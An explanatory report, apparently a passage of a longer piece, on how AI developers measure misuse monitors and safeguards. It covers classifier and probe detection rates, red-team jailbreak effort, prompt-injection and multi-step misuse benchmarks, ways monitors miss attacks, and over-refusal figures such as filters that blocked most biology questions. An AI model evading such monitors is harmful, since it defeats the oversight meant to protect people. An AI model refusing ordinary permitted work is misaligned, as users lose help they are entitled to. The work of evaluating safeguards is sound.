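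The first version refused 44% of requests, and few people would pay for a model that did that, so the team built a second version that covered only chemical weapons. They described harmless uses in much more detail, reset the thresholds, made the training data more varied and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. The model refused 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. These attempts were of kinds left out of the classifiers' training. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

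The 95% figure comes from a version that added few refusals but faced only automated tests. Human red-teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking a different system, a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The extra refusals were also more noticeable on chemistry questions than in everyday use.

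*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic developed in stages. Anthropic first replaced the separate request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads an answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic then put a classifier that uses less compute in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. In the final system, a probe on the model's internal activations does this first check and passes on about 5.5%.

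They compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious jailbreaks found by red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The final system's refusal rate is based on a month of scoring live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025.

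The largest gain is in computation, which fell about fortyfold from the exchange classifier to the final system. A probe reuses calculations the model has already made. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, so for exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe.

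The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which the paper emphasises, is less informative because the first figure comes from a different classifier, with different rules, protecting an older model. The previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence for better detection is also weaker than it looks from the rates alone. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. At the previous generation's rate per query, they would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of queries. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, if discoveries were independent. The comparison is also rough because the protected models differed, as did the questions and payments in some rounds.

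No jailbreak in the final round got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The two-classifier system had passed the same test, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Weighing different errors at Google

Cyber misuse is harder to separate from ordinary work because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect cyber misuse in requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

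In the running example, these weights make one miss count as much as 100,000 false alarms, even though the weight on false alarms is 50 and the weight on misses is 5. The weights apply to percentages, so one percentage point of false alarms counts the same as ten percentage points of misses. Because there is far more harmless traffic than harmful traffic, the former is 100,000 exchanges a day and the latter is one.

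The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, which in the running example values one miss at 20,000 false alarms. They changed it to 5 because the probes were missing too much, and published both sets of results. For the probe design they chose for further experiments, the two weights gave:

| Test set | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
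| Short security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Long conversations about security | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| *Attacks detected* | | |
| Short requests | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 60.6% | 73.8% |
| Known jailbreaks | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| Automated red-teaming | 30.4% | 57.5% |

Raising the weight on misses almost doubled detection in the automated red-teaming test, in which another Gemini model rewrote the attacks. It also more than tripled the share of ordinary prompts that the probe flagged. If the 0.7% false-alarm rate held for all 10 million daily exchanges in the running example, the probe would wrongly flag 70,000 of them a day.

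A single detection rate is also a poor measure of a probe, because the rate varies with the type of attack. With the higher weight on misses, the same probe catches 98% of known jailbreaks but 58% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's final system, this one flags a request on the probe's score alone if that score is high enough. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared it with. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

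### OpenAI's reported detection rates

OpenAI has published detection rates for its misuse monitors in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The OpenAI card for ChatGPT agent, an assistant released in July 2025 that can browse the web and use software, describes two stages. A fast "topical classifier" checks whether content is about biology. If so, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. The company measured the stages separately:

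| Monitor | Detection rate | Precision | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Prompts and answers resembling live traffic, with synthetic labels for biology |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Difficult biology cases labelled by experts, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed |

The 96% and 83.8% figures measure different things, so their product, about 80%, is not an overall detection rate. The 96% is the share of biology content that the classifier identifies as biology, and most biology is harmless. OpenAI set the threshold so that this share would be at least 95%. The 83.8% is the share of dangerous content that the reasoning monitor caught in a set of cases chosen to be difficult, so the monitor may do better on plain requests.

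The precision figures are just as hard to apply to live traffic, because the false-alarm rate they imply depends on the share of test cases that were dangerous. The reasoning monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the safe cases if half the cases in its test were dangerous, but about 5% if a tenth were. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous exchanges, and that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

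Such safeguards covered more content with later models. OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a level in its risk framework that requires safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses several topical classifiers and sends an exchange to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. This raises detection at the first stage but gives the second stage more exchanges to review. In some higher-risk uses, a classifier on the model's activations can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. A false alarm here causes the user a short wait, so OpenAI can set a more sensitive threshold than it could if every alarm ended in a refusal.

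OpenAI evaluated Astra's two stages together, which avoids multiplying unrelated rates. The test cases were borderline or possibly high-risk exchanges from live traffic, conversations that its own investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that the company had not seen in use. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed comparably to GPT-5.5. Conversations that investigators already know about can't represent misuse that nobody has noticed, a general weakness of test sets.

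SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra, with its safeguards in place, on requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. Astra therefore answered harmful requests about half as often as Sol, but refused harmless ones almost five times as often. SecureBio also counted answers in which the model avoided the question as refusals, so these rates describe the whole system and can't show how much of the difference came from the monitor.

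### Loosening Fable 5's biology filters

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. They triggered in under 5% of sessions, but most people don't ask an AI model about biology. A filter can have a low overall rate of false alarms and still block nearly everything a biologist asks.

Anthropic expected the filters to frustrate biologists, and users did complain. The company launched with strict filters because its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. Building more precise filters first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by passing blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 5, so users got a weaker answer instead of none.

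In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one trained on rewritten rules. In its tests, the change cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 can now help with everyday health questions, biology lessons and more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

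Anthropic gives no detection rate from before or after the change. It reports only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on what it is meant to catch, which could mean a small or fairly large loss of detection. In the bell-curve example, if a company removed 85% of false alarms just by raising the threshold, its detection rate would fall from 90% to about 78%.

A better classifier could avoid that loss, because retraining can improve the whole curve. Anthropic says that it moved the boundary closer to dangerous content and that the new classifier is better at telling similar requests apart. To show how much each change contributed, the company could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish both detection rates. It would have to use one definition of "harmful" for both, because the rules changed as well.

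### Exempting vetted users

Biologists and security researchers set off many false alarms because their work resembles the misuse that monitors are meant to detect. A company can loosen its filters for people it has vetted and keep them strict for everyone else. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals more permissive safeguards on some of its models. OpenAI has access programmes for biology and cybersecurity.

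Exemptions can make a very large difference to the people who get them. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive security work with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders:

| Task | Completed with standard safeguards | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system's defences by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

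Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, so the exemption is far from complete. Many of the blocks Daybreak Blue removes are deliberate rather than classifier mistakes. OpenAI keeps some kinds of security work from the general public, and the same request can count as misuse from a stranger and as legitimate work from a vetted defender.

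By the precision formula, the same monitor is more precise where misuse is more common. The monitor in the running example has a precision of 0.09% when one exchange in a million is harmful. If a company ran it only on accounts where one exchange in a thousand is harmful, its precision would be about 47%. Among carefully vetted users, where misuse should be even rarer than in general traffic, almost every flag would be false. So it makes sense to use a lower threshold for suspicious accounts and a higher one for trusted accounts, if the company can tell them apart.

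A mistake in vetting can undo much of the benefit. Suppose exempt accounts send 1% of traffic, and the monitor doesn't screen them at all. If misuse is as common there as elsewhere, overall detection falls only from 90% to 89.1%. But if one dishonest researcher, or a thief using a researcher's account, sends five of the day's ten harmful exchanges, detection falls to 45%. A dishonest researcher may also be better able to use the answers than most people the monitor stops.

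OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model for Astra. Individual members must turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue, and the company keeps monitoring in place and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI accepted that the safety of the whole system would depend partly on its planned access programme, including participating customers' security. It considered the risk minimal because of its vetting and strict conditions, but classifier tests can't confirm that judgement because it is about people and institutions.

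Exemptions seem much safer when they remove only the blocking. If the company still records what exempt users do and reviews it afterwards, it has a chance of noticing a stolen account before the thief finishes a long project. Anthropic lost that chance with its contractors' chats, because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logs.

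## What do test sets and red teams show about detection rates?

To measure a detection rate, a company runs its monitor on cases that people have labelled harmful and counts how many it flags. It also runs the monitor on harmless cases, at the same alarm threshold, to find the false-positive rate. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful cases, the measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to between 88% and 92%.

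A test set can give a misleading detection rate, however large it is, if its mix of cases differs from live traffic. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of plain harmful requests and 50% of disguised ones. If 80% of the harmful requests in the test set are plain, it catches 86% of them overall. If 80% of the harmful requests in live traffic are disguised, it catches only 59%. Nobody knows the mix in live traffic, including the developer who chose the mix in the test set.

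### How test sets differ from live traffic

Real misuse is rare and the records are private, so researchers often have language models write their test cases. In the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built, a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and made up every tool result. A monitor might do well on such a set by recognizing patterns in Gemma's writing, and real attackers may do things Gemma would never generate. The researchers also ran monitors based on other models, to check that their results didn't depend on Gemma judging its own output. This check was sensible, but it couldn't make the transcripts more like real misuse. They accept that good results on their benchmark don't show how a monitor would do against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

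Many test sets are also only in English. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that a capable model may understand a language that its weaker monitor doesn't. A company that serves users in 50 languages would need a detection rate for each language, or at least for each group of similar languages.

Even a representative test set goes out of date as users find new jailbreaks and the company releases new models. Developers also retrain monitors on missed cases, after which a high score on those cases mostly shows that the retraining worked.

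Some labels are wrong or open to dispute. Pramod and colleagues had AI models mark the message at which an agent first committed to something harmful. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. Label errors limit how high a detection rate anyone can verify. If 5% of the "harmful" cases in a set are really harmless, a perfect monitor will score 95%. A test on such a set could not confirm the 99.7% detection rate that the company with 95% coverage needed in the earlier example.

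Researchers can also make a monitor look better than it is by choosing its threshold on the same cases they use to score it. Pramod and colleagues did this in their main results. When they chose thresholds on separate cases instead, the share of multi-step misuse that their Gemma monitors caught in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

### General models against specialised products

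Companies that can't build their own monitor can buy or download one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of these products with general language models that were simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, sorted into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of these prompts. The harmful prompts cover 11 kinds of harm.

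| System | Type | Direct requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | General model | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Product | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
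| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table seems to have its two detection columns swapped, so the table above switches them back. The summary lists LLM Guard as detecting 79.9% of direct requests, but the paper's breakdown by type of harm shows that it detected almost none of them.

GPT-4 did better than every product on both kinds of request, though its lead over NeMo on direct requests was tiny. NeMo is itself a language model, GPT-3.5, with a carefully written prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general capability matters more for detecting misuse than specialised training. That is plausible for the systems they tested, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations behind current models, and the products may have changed too. The researchers also had no access to the monitors that large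 AI companies build for themselves.

The systems also ran at very different false-positive rates, so the table doesn't show which would detect the most if those rates were equal. Even GPT-4's rate of 1.5% would produce 150,000 false alarms a day on the 10 million exchanges in the running example.

Detection rates differ widely between types of harm, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice. No system caught more than 47% of those requests for advice, perhaps because the models and the people who labelled the set disagreed about what was harmful. Each type of harm has only about 30 direct requests, so a system that catches all of them could still have a true detection rate of about 90%.

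LLM Guard catches four in five jailbreaks but almost no plain requests for help with serious harm. If the model behind it reliably refuses plain requests, LLM Guard may still add protection against the requests the model would otherwise answer. BELLS doesn't test this, because it scores monitors without checking which requests a particular model would have answered.

Mariaccia and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. So asking a model to check a request separately can stop some answers it would otherwise have given.

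### Misuse spread over many steps

BELLS tests one message at a time. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents carrying out longer tasks. In some, the user spreads a harmful task over several requests, typically seven. Others contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads, such as an email.

These are the results for four Gemma-based monitors on tasks spread over several requests, with false-positive rates of at most 10%. "In time" again means between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completes the harmful goal.

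| What the monitor judges | Flagged at any point | First flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The user's tasks together, given the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a separate step has picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest detection rate had the worst timing. Almost all the badly timed flags were early, though, and an early flag on a harmful project can still stop it. Of the 21 early flags the researchers read, most came at preparatory steps, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. The low figures in the last column therefore matter less to a company that wants to prevent misuse than to one that wants to let an agent do legitimate preparatory work and interrupt it only when it turns to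 harm.

The second monitor in the table did barely better than guessing on prompt injection. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, was 0.52, and guessing gives 0.5. Its AUC was 0.96 on tasks spread over several requests, so testing only one of the two threats would have missed the difference. When the researchers had it judge the agent's action instead of the user's tasks, its AUC rose to 0.985 on prompt injection and fell by less than 0.01 on the tasks spread over several requests.

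Pramod and colleagues also made copies of harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses partway through. With most underlying models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because no harm follows, though an ordinary test set would count them as successes because the user did ask for something harmful.

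### Catching what the model already refuses

A monitor prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have given a harmful answer. Karne (2026) measured how well monitors do on requests the model would have answered harmfully, in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

The study took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and worded each in three ways with the same intent. Two AI judges checked that the intent had not changed, and two people confirmed it. Karne sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Wording greatly affected the results, with the model answering 12 of the 647 requests in one version and 340 in another.

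Karne ran seven monitors on the same requests, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Four were text classifiers and three read the model's internal activations. In the wording that the model answered most often, they performed as follows:

| Monitor | Detection rate on refused requests | Detection rate on answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
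| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Attention probe (activations) | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Linear probe (activations) | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |

Every monitor did worse on requests that the model answered than on those it refused. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap is small enough to be due to chance, but in another wording this monitor caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones. The usual statistics don't show the problem. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 in this wording and still missed more than half of the answered requests.

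This is probably because the model and the monitors react to the same features of the wording. Karne measured how harmful a request appeared in the internal states of the model and one of the classifiers, and both measurements changed with the wording even though the intent stayed the same. In an experiment on Qwen3Guard, adding the average effect of a wording change to its internal state, without changing the text, raised the share of requests it flagged from 26% to 100% among those the model had answered.

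Shared weaknesses make it less useful to add more monitors. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another, the best single monitor let 153 through. Adding a second monitor reduced that to 108 at best, but the pair also flagged more harmless prompts. When Karne loosened the single monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the pair, it let 116 through, so the second monitor had contributed very little. All seven monitors together, held to a 1% false-positive rate, let 184 through, more than the best one alone.

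Anthropic had better results with its own classifiers, since its activation probe and text classifier made different mistakes and worked well together. A company should therefore test a combination of monitors on requests that its model answers, rather than assume that two monitors are better than one.

Retraining helped more. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its detection rate on new requests that the model had answered rose from 24% to 98%. But the retrained monitor also flagged 16% of harmless requests in one of the wordings, up from less than 1%. Training it on harmless requests in all three wordings as well reduced this to 1.1%, with detection at 89%. It still flagged 9% of innocent questions containing a violent word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4% for the original monitor.

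The study used only single-message requests in English. Karne left out the most sensitive topics because the AI model that rewrote the requests refused them, so the results are least informative about the weapons that most worry developers. The monitors judged only the request. A classifier that also reads the answer, as Anthropic's does, might close some of the gap, because a harmful answer may be easier to recognise than the request behind it.

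### What a catch is worth

The consequence for measurement is simple. If a model answers a share *a* of harmful requests, and the monitor catches a share *d* of the ones it answers, then the share that ends in a harmful answer is:

a × (1 − d)

The detection rate on refused requests doesn't appear in this formula. Here are two invented monitors for a model that receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 900 of them:

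| | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Overall detection rate | Harmful answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 89.5% | 60 |
| Monitor B | 450 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 53% | 20 |

Monitor B prevents twice as many harmful answers as monitor A, even though A scores far better on an ordinary test set. To find out which monitor prevents more, the developer has to give the harmful requests to the model first and then score each monitor only on the requests the model answers. Karne estimates that this takes a few thousand sampled responses and a judge to label them, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. The developer has to repeat the test for every new model, because each model refuses different requests.

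Karne goes further and argues that catching a request the model would have refused adds nothing. This is true if the monitor's only job is to block answers, but a flag can also alert the company to a suspicious account. A user may get an answer to an eleventh request after the model refuses the first ten, and a company that noticed those ten can restrict the account before then. So companies should publish both the detection rate on answered requests, which shows how much harm the monitor blocks, and the rate on all harmful requests, which shows how often it detects attempted misuse.

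### Effort as a measure

A percentage is a poor summary of how well a monitor withstands skilled attackers. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts and the last one produces a universal jailbreak, the safeguards have stopped 99.9% of attempts, yet anybody who learns the method can get through every time. The percentage also depends on how many hopeless attempts the team made. Red teams therefore often report how much effort it took to get through, in hours, queries or money, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, this effort determines how much the safeguards reduce risk.

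The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a strong universal jailbreak, one that gets prohibited information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but the time needed varied enormously. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives these examples:

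| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute's report emphasised the roughly fortyfold improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The second row shows why such a figure can mislead. Developers have put most of their effort into a few kinds of misuse, so a model can look robust in its system card and, as Davies points out, fail publicly on other requests soon after release. The institute found that even within one kind of misuse, models sometimes answered a malicious request without a jailbreak.

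Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. It thinks the effort companies put into their defences matters much more. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will withstand attacks.

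A later test had a similar result for cyber misuse. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's test, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final one worked.

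These times are also imprecise, because finding a jailbreak involves luck. If experts find jailbreaks at random at a steady rate, a single find after seven hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. On the same assumption, if the 10 minutes and the 7 hours each come from one search, the true improvement could range from almost none to more than a thousandfold. The institute has tested more than 30 systems, so it has more evidence than these two times for its view that the best safeguards have improved. But a company that wanted to show it had met a target of, say, 20 hours would need several independent searches.

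Expert hours are also hard to translate into the time a real attacker would need. A novice might take weeks to find what an expert finds in seven hours, or might copy the expert's method from a website in a minute. Seven hours of extra work wouldn't deter someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, unless the company keeps closing jailbreaks.

Automation makes hours an even less meaningful measure of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Money is probably a better unit for automated attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke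 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a minimum only for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and an attacker with a better method might spend less.

### Five steps for judging safeguards

With so many ways to measure safeguards, a developer could pick whichever gives the most flattering result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps that make this harder:

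1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for example from red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
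4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can undo a good result.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, write down the reasons, and show them to outsiders for criticism.

A developer that states its requirement before seeing the results can't easily lower it afterward. But the developer still writes the requirement. The institute's example is that the safeguards must stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model's help. Taken literally, this allows no misses, and probably no current model would pass, since the institute has broken every system it has tested. A developer could make the requirement testable by adding a number, such as the minimum hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak, or the minimum detection rate on harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer.

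A developer needs both test sets and red teams because a monitor could do well on one and badly on the other. A fixed test set shows how the monitor treats many ordinary requests, including those from careless people who never try a jailbreak, while a red team shows how long a determined person takes to find an attack the test set lacks.

### What bug bounties can establish

The institute lists bug bounties as one way to get evidence from outsiders. A valid report proves that a jailbreak exists and that at least one person could find it for the reward offered. The company can then fix the fault and look for similar ones. A bounty also brings in people with a wider range of ideas than a small red team has.

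A bounty can't measure a detection rate, because participants choose what to try and the company usually doesn't know about the attempts they made elsewhere. It also can't show that no jailbreak exists. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguards may be strong, few people may have tried, or somebody may have found a jailbreak and not reported it.

The size of a reward limits how much we can infer when nobody claims it. Someone who expects to work 100 hours for an even chance of $15,000 can expect to earn $75 an hour. If the chance is one in ten, that falls to $15, and most skilled people would rather do something else. An unclaimed $15,000 reward is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak would take 1,000 hours to find, and even weaker evidence that a state or criminal group willing to pay far more would fail to find one.

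A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people no reason to report one that works on only a few dangerous requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) argues that these narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous, and says that an alleged one for cyber misuse led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The article also reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. When there are that many, paying for and fixing one barely changes how long the next person has to search. To show that its repairs are working, a company would have to publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how the time between valid reports changed.

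## How can misses be counted in live traffic when misuse is rare?

A company has to estimate the number of misses from the traffic its monitor didn't flag. In the running example, it would be looking for one harmful exchange a day among almost 10 million.

### Random samples and the rule of three

The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 and find nothing harmful. The rest of the unflagged traffic may still contain misses, but if it contained very many, the sample would probably have included at least one.

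Let *p* be the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful. One random exchange is harmless with probability 1 − p, so *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. For small *p*, this is very close to e^(−np). To find the largest *p* that a clean sample leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

```
e^(−np) = 0.05
np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
p ≈ 3/n
```

If a random sample of *n* exchanges contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of traffic is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the harmful share were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would come up clean.

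For 30,000 clean samples the bound is one in 10,000, which allows about 1,000 misses a day. The monitor catches 9 harmful exchanges a day, so its detection rate could be as low as 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%. The true rate in the example is 90%. Larger samples narrow the gap slowly:

| Clean samples | Most misses per day | Lowest detection rate | Reviewer-days, at 200 exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 150 |
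| 300,000 | 100 | 8% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 10 | 47% | 15,000 |
| 30 million | 1 | 90% | 150,000 |

To show that its monitor misses no more than 10 harmful exchanges a day, the company needs to review about 3 million sampled exchanges and find no misses among them, which would take 60 people a year. Even then, it could claim only that the monitor catches about half of harmful exchanges.

The company will almost never get the result in the last row. If the monitor misses one exchange a day, a random sample of 30 million exchanges would contain three misses on average, and would contain none only 5% of the time. A company can therefore expect to prove a 90% detection rate this way only if its monitor does better than 90%. When a sample does contain misses, the bound rises to about 4.7/n for one miss and 6.3/n for two. With one miss in a sample of 3 million, there could be up to 16 misses a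 day.

Few companies could read 3 million exchanges in a day, but at 100,000 a day they could finish in a month. The result is then a monthly average, which can hide a bad day. Suppose a new jailbreak lets 200 harmful exchanges through on one day before the company closes it. That day's 1% sample has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and averaged over the month they come to about seven a day, which is still within the bound of 10.

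OpenAI samples more heavily in a system that looks for misbehaviour by its own models. According to NDTV Profit's account of a company post of 29 October 2026, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes a first screen to an AI reviewer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company is still assessing whether that screen catches unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

In the running example, a 5% sample would be about 500,000 exchanges a day. If one day's sample contained no misses, the upper bound on misses in all traffic would be about 60 a day. After six such days in a row, it would be about 10 a day. Reading 500,000 exchanges a day would take 2,500 people, so an AI model would have to do most of the reading.

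Random sampling has an advantage over a more sensitive monitor when misuse takes many requests. If a project has 60 unflagged exchanges, a 5% random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That holds even if the person can evade the monitor every time, because evading it doesn't affect which exchanges are sampled. But the reviewer still has to recognise the exchange as harmful, and a single step of a long project may look innocent.

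### When reviewers make mistakes

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful exchange they read. If they recognise only half, the upper bound on the miss rate doubles to 6/n, and 3 million clean samples are consistent with up to 20 misses a day instead of 10. If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of misuse, no number of samples can put an upper bound on how often it is missed.

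Labeling harmless exchanges as harmful can distort the estimate even more than overlooking harmful ones. Suppose very careful reviewers wrongly label one harmless exchange in 10,000 as harmful. In 3 million samples, they would report about 300 false misses, compared with an expected 0.3 real ones. Scaled up to all traffic, the false misses would come to about 1,000 a day, and a monitor with a 90% detection rate would appear to catch less than 1% of misuse.

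The company can fix most of these false labels by having experts reread the 300 reported misses, which would take one person less than two days. It can't do the same for harmful exchanges that reviewers marked harmless, because those are mixed in with millions of others. Instead, it can add known harmful cases to the reviewers' queue and count how many they spot, a small version of the seeded tests that auditors can use. If reviewers spot 80%, the company divides its bound by 0.8. This correction is accurate only to the extent that the known cases resemble the real misses.

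### Sampling where misses are more likely

Most exchanges in a random sample are obviously harmless, such as those about recipes and holiday plans. The company can find more misses with the same amount of reading by concentrating on exchanges that scored just below the alarm threshold.

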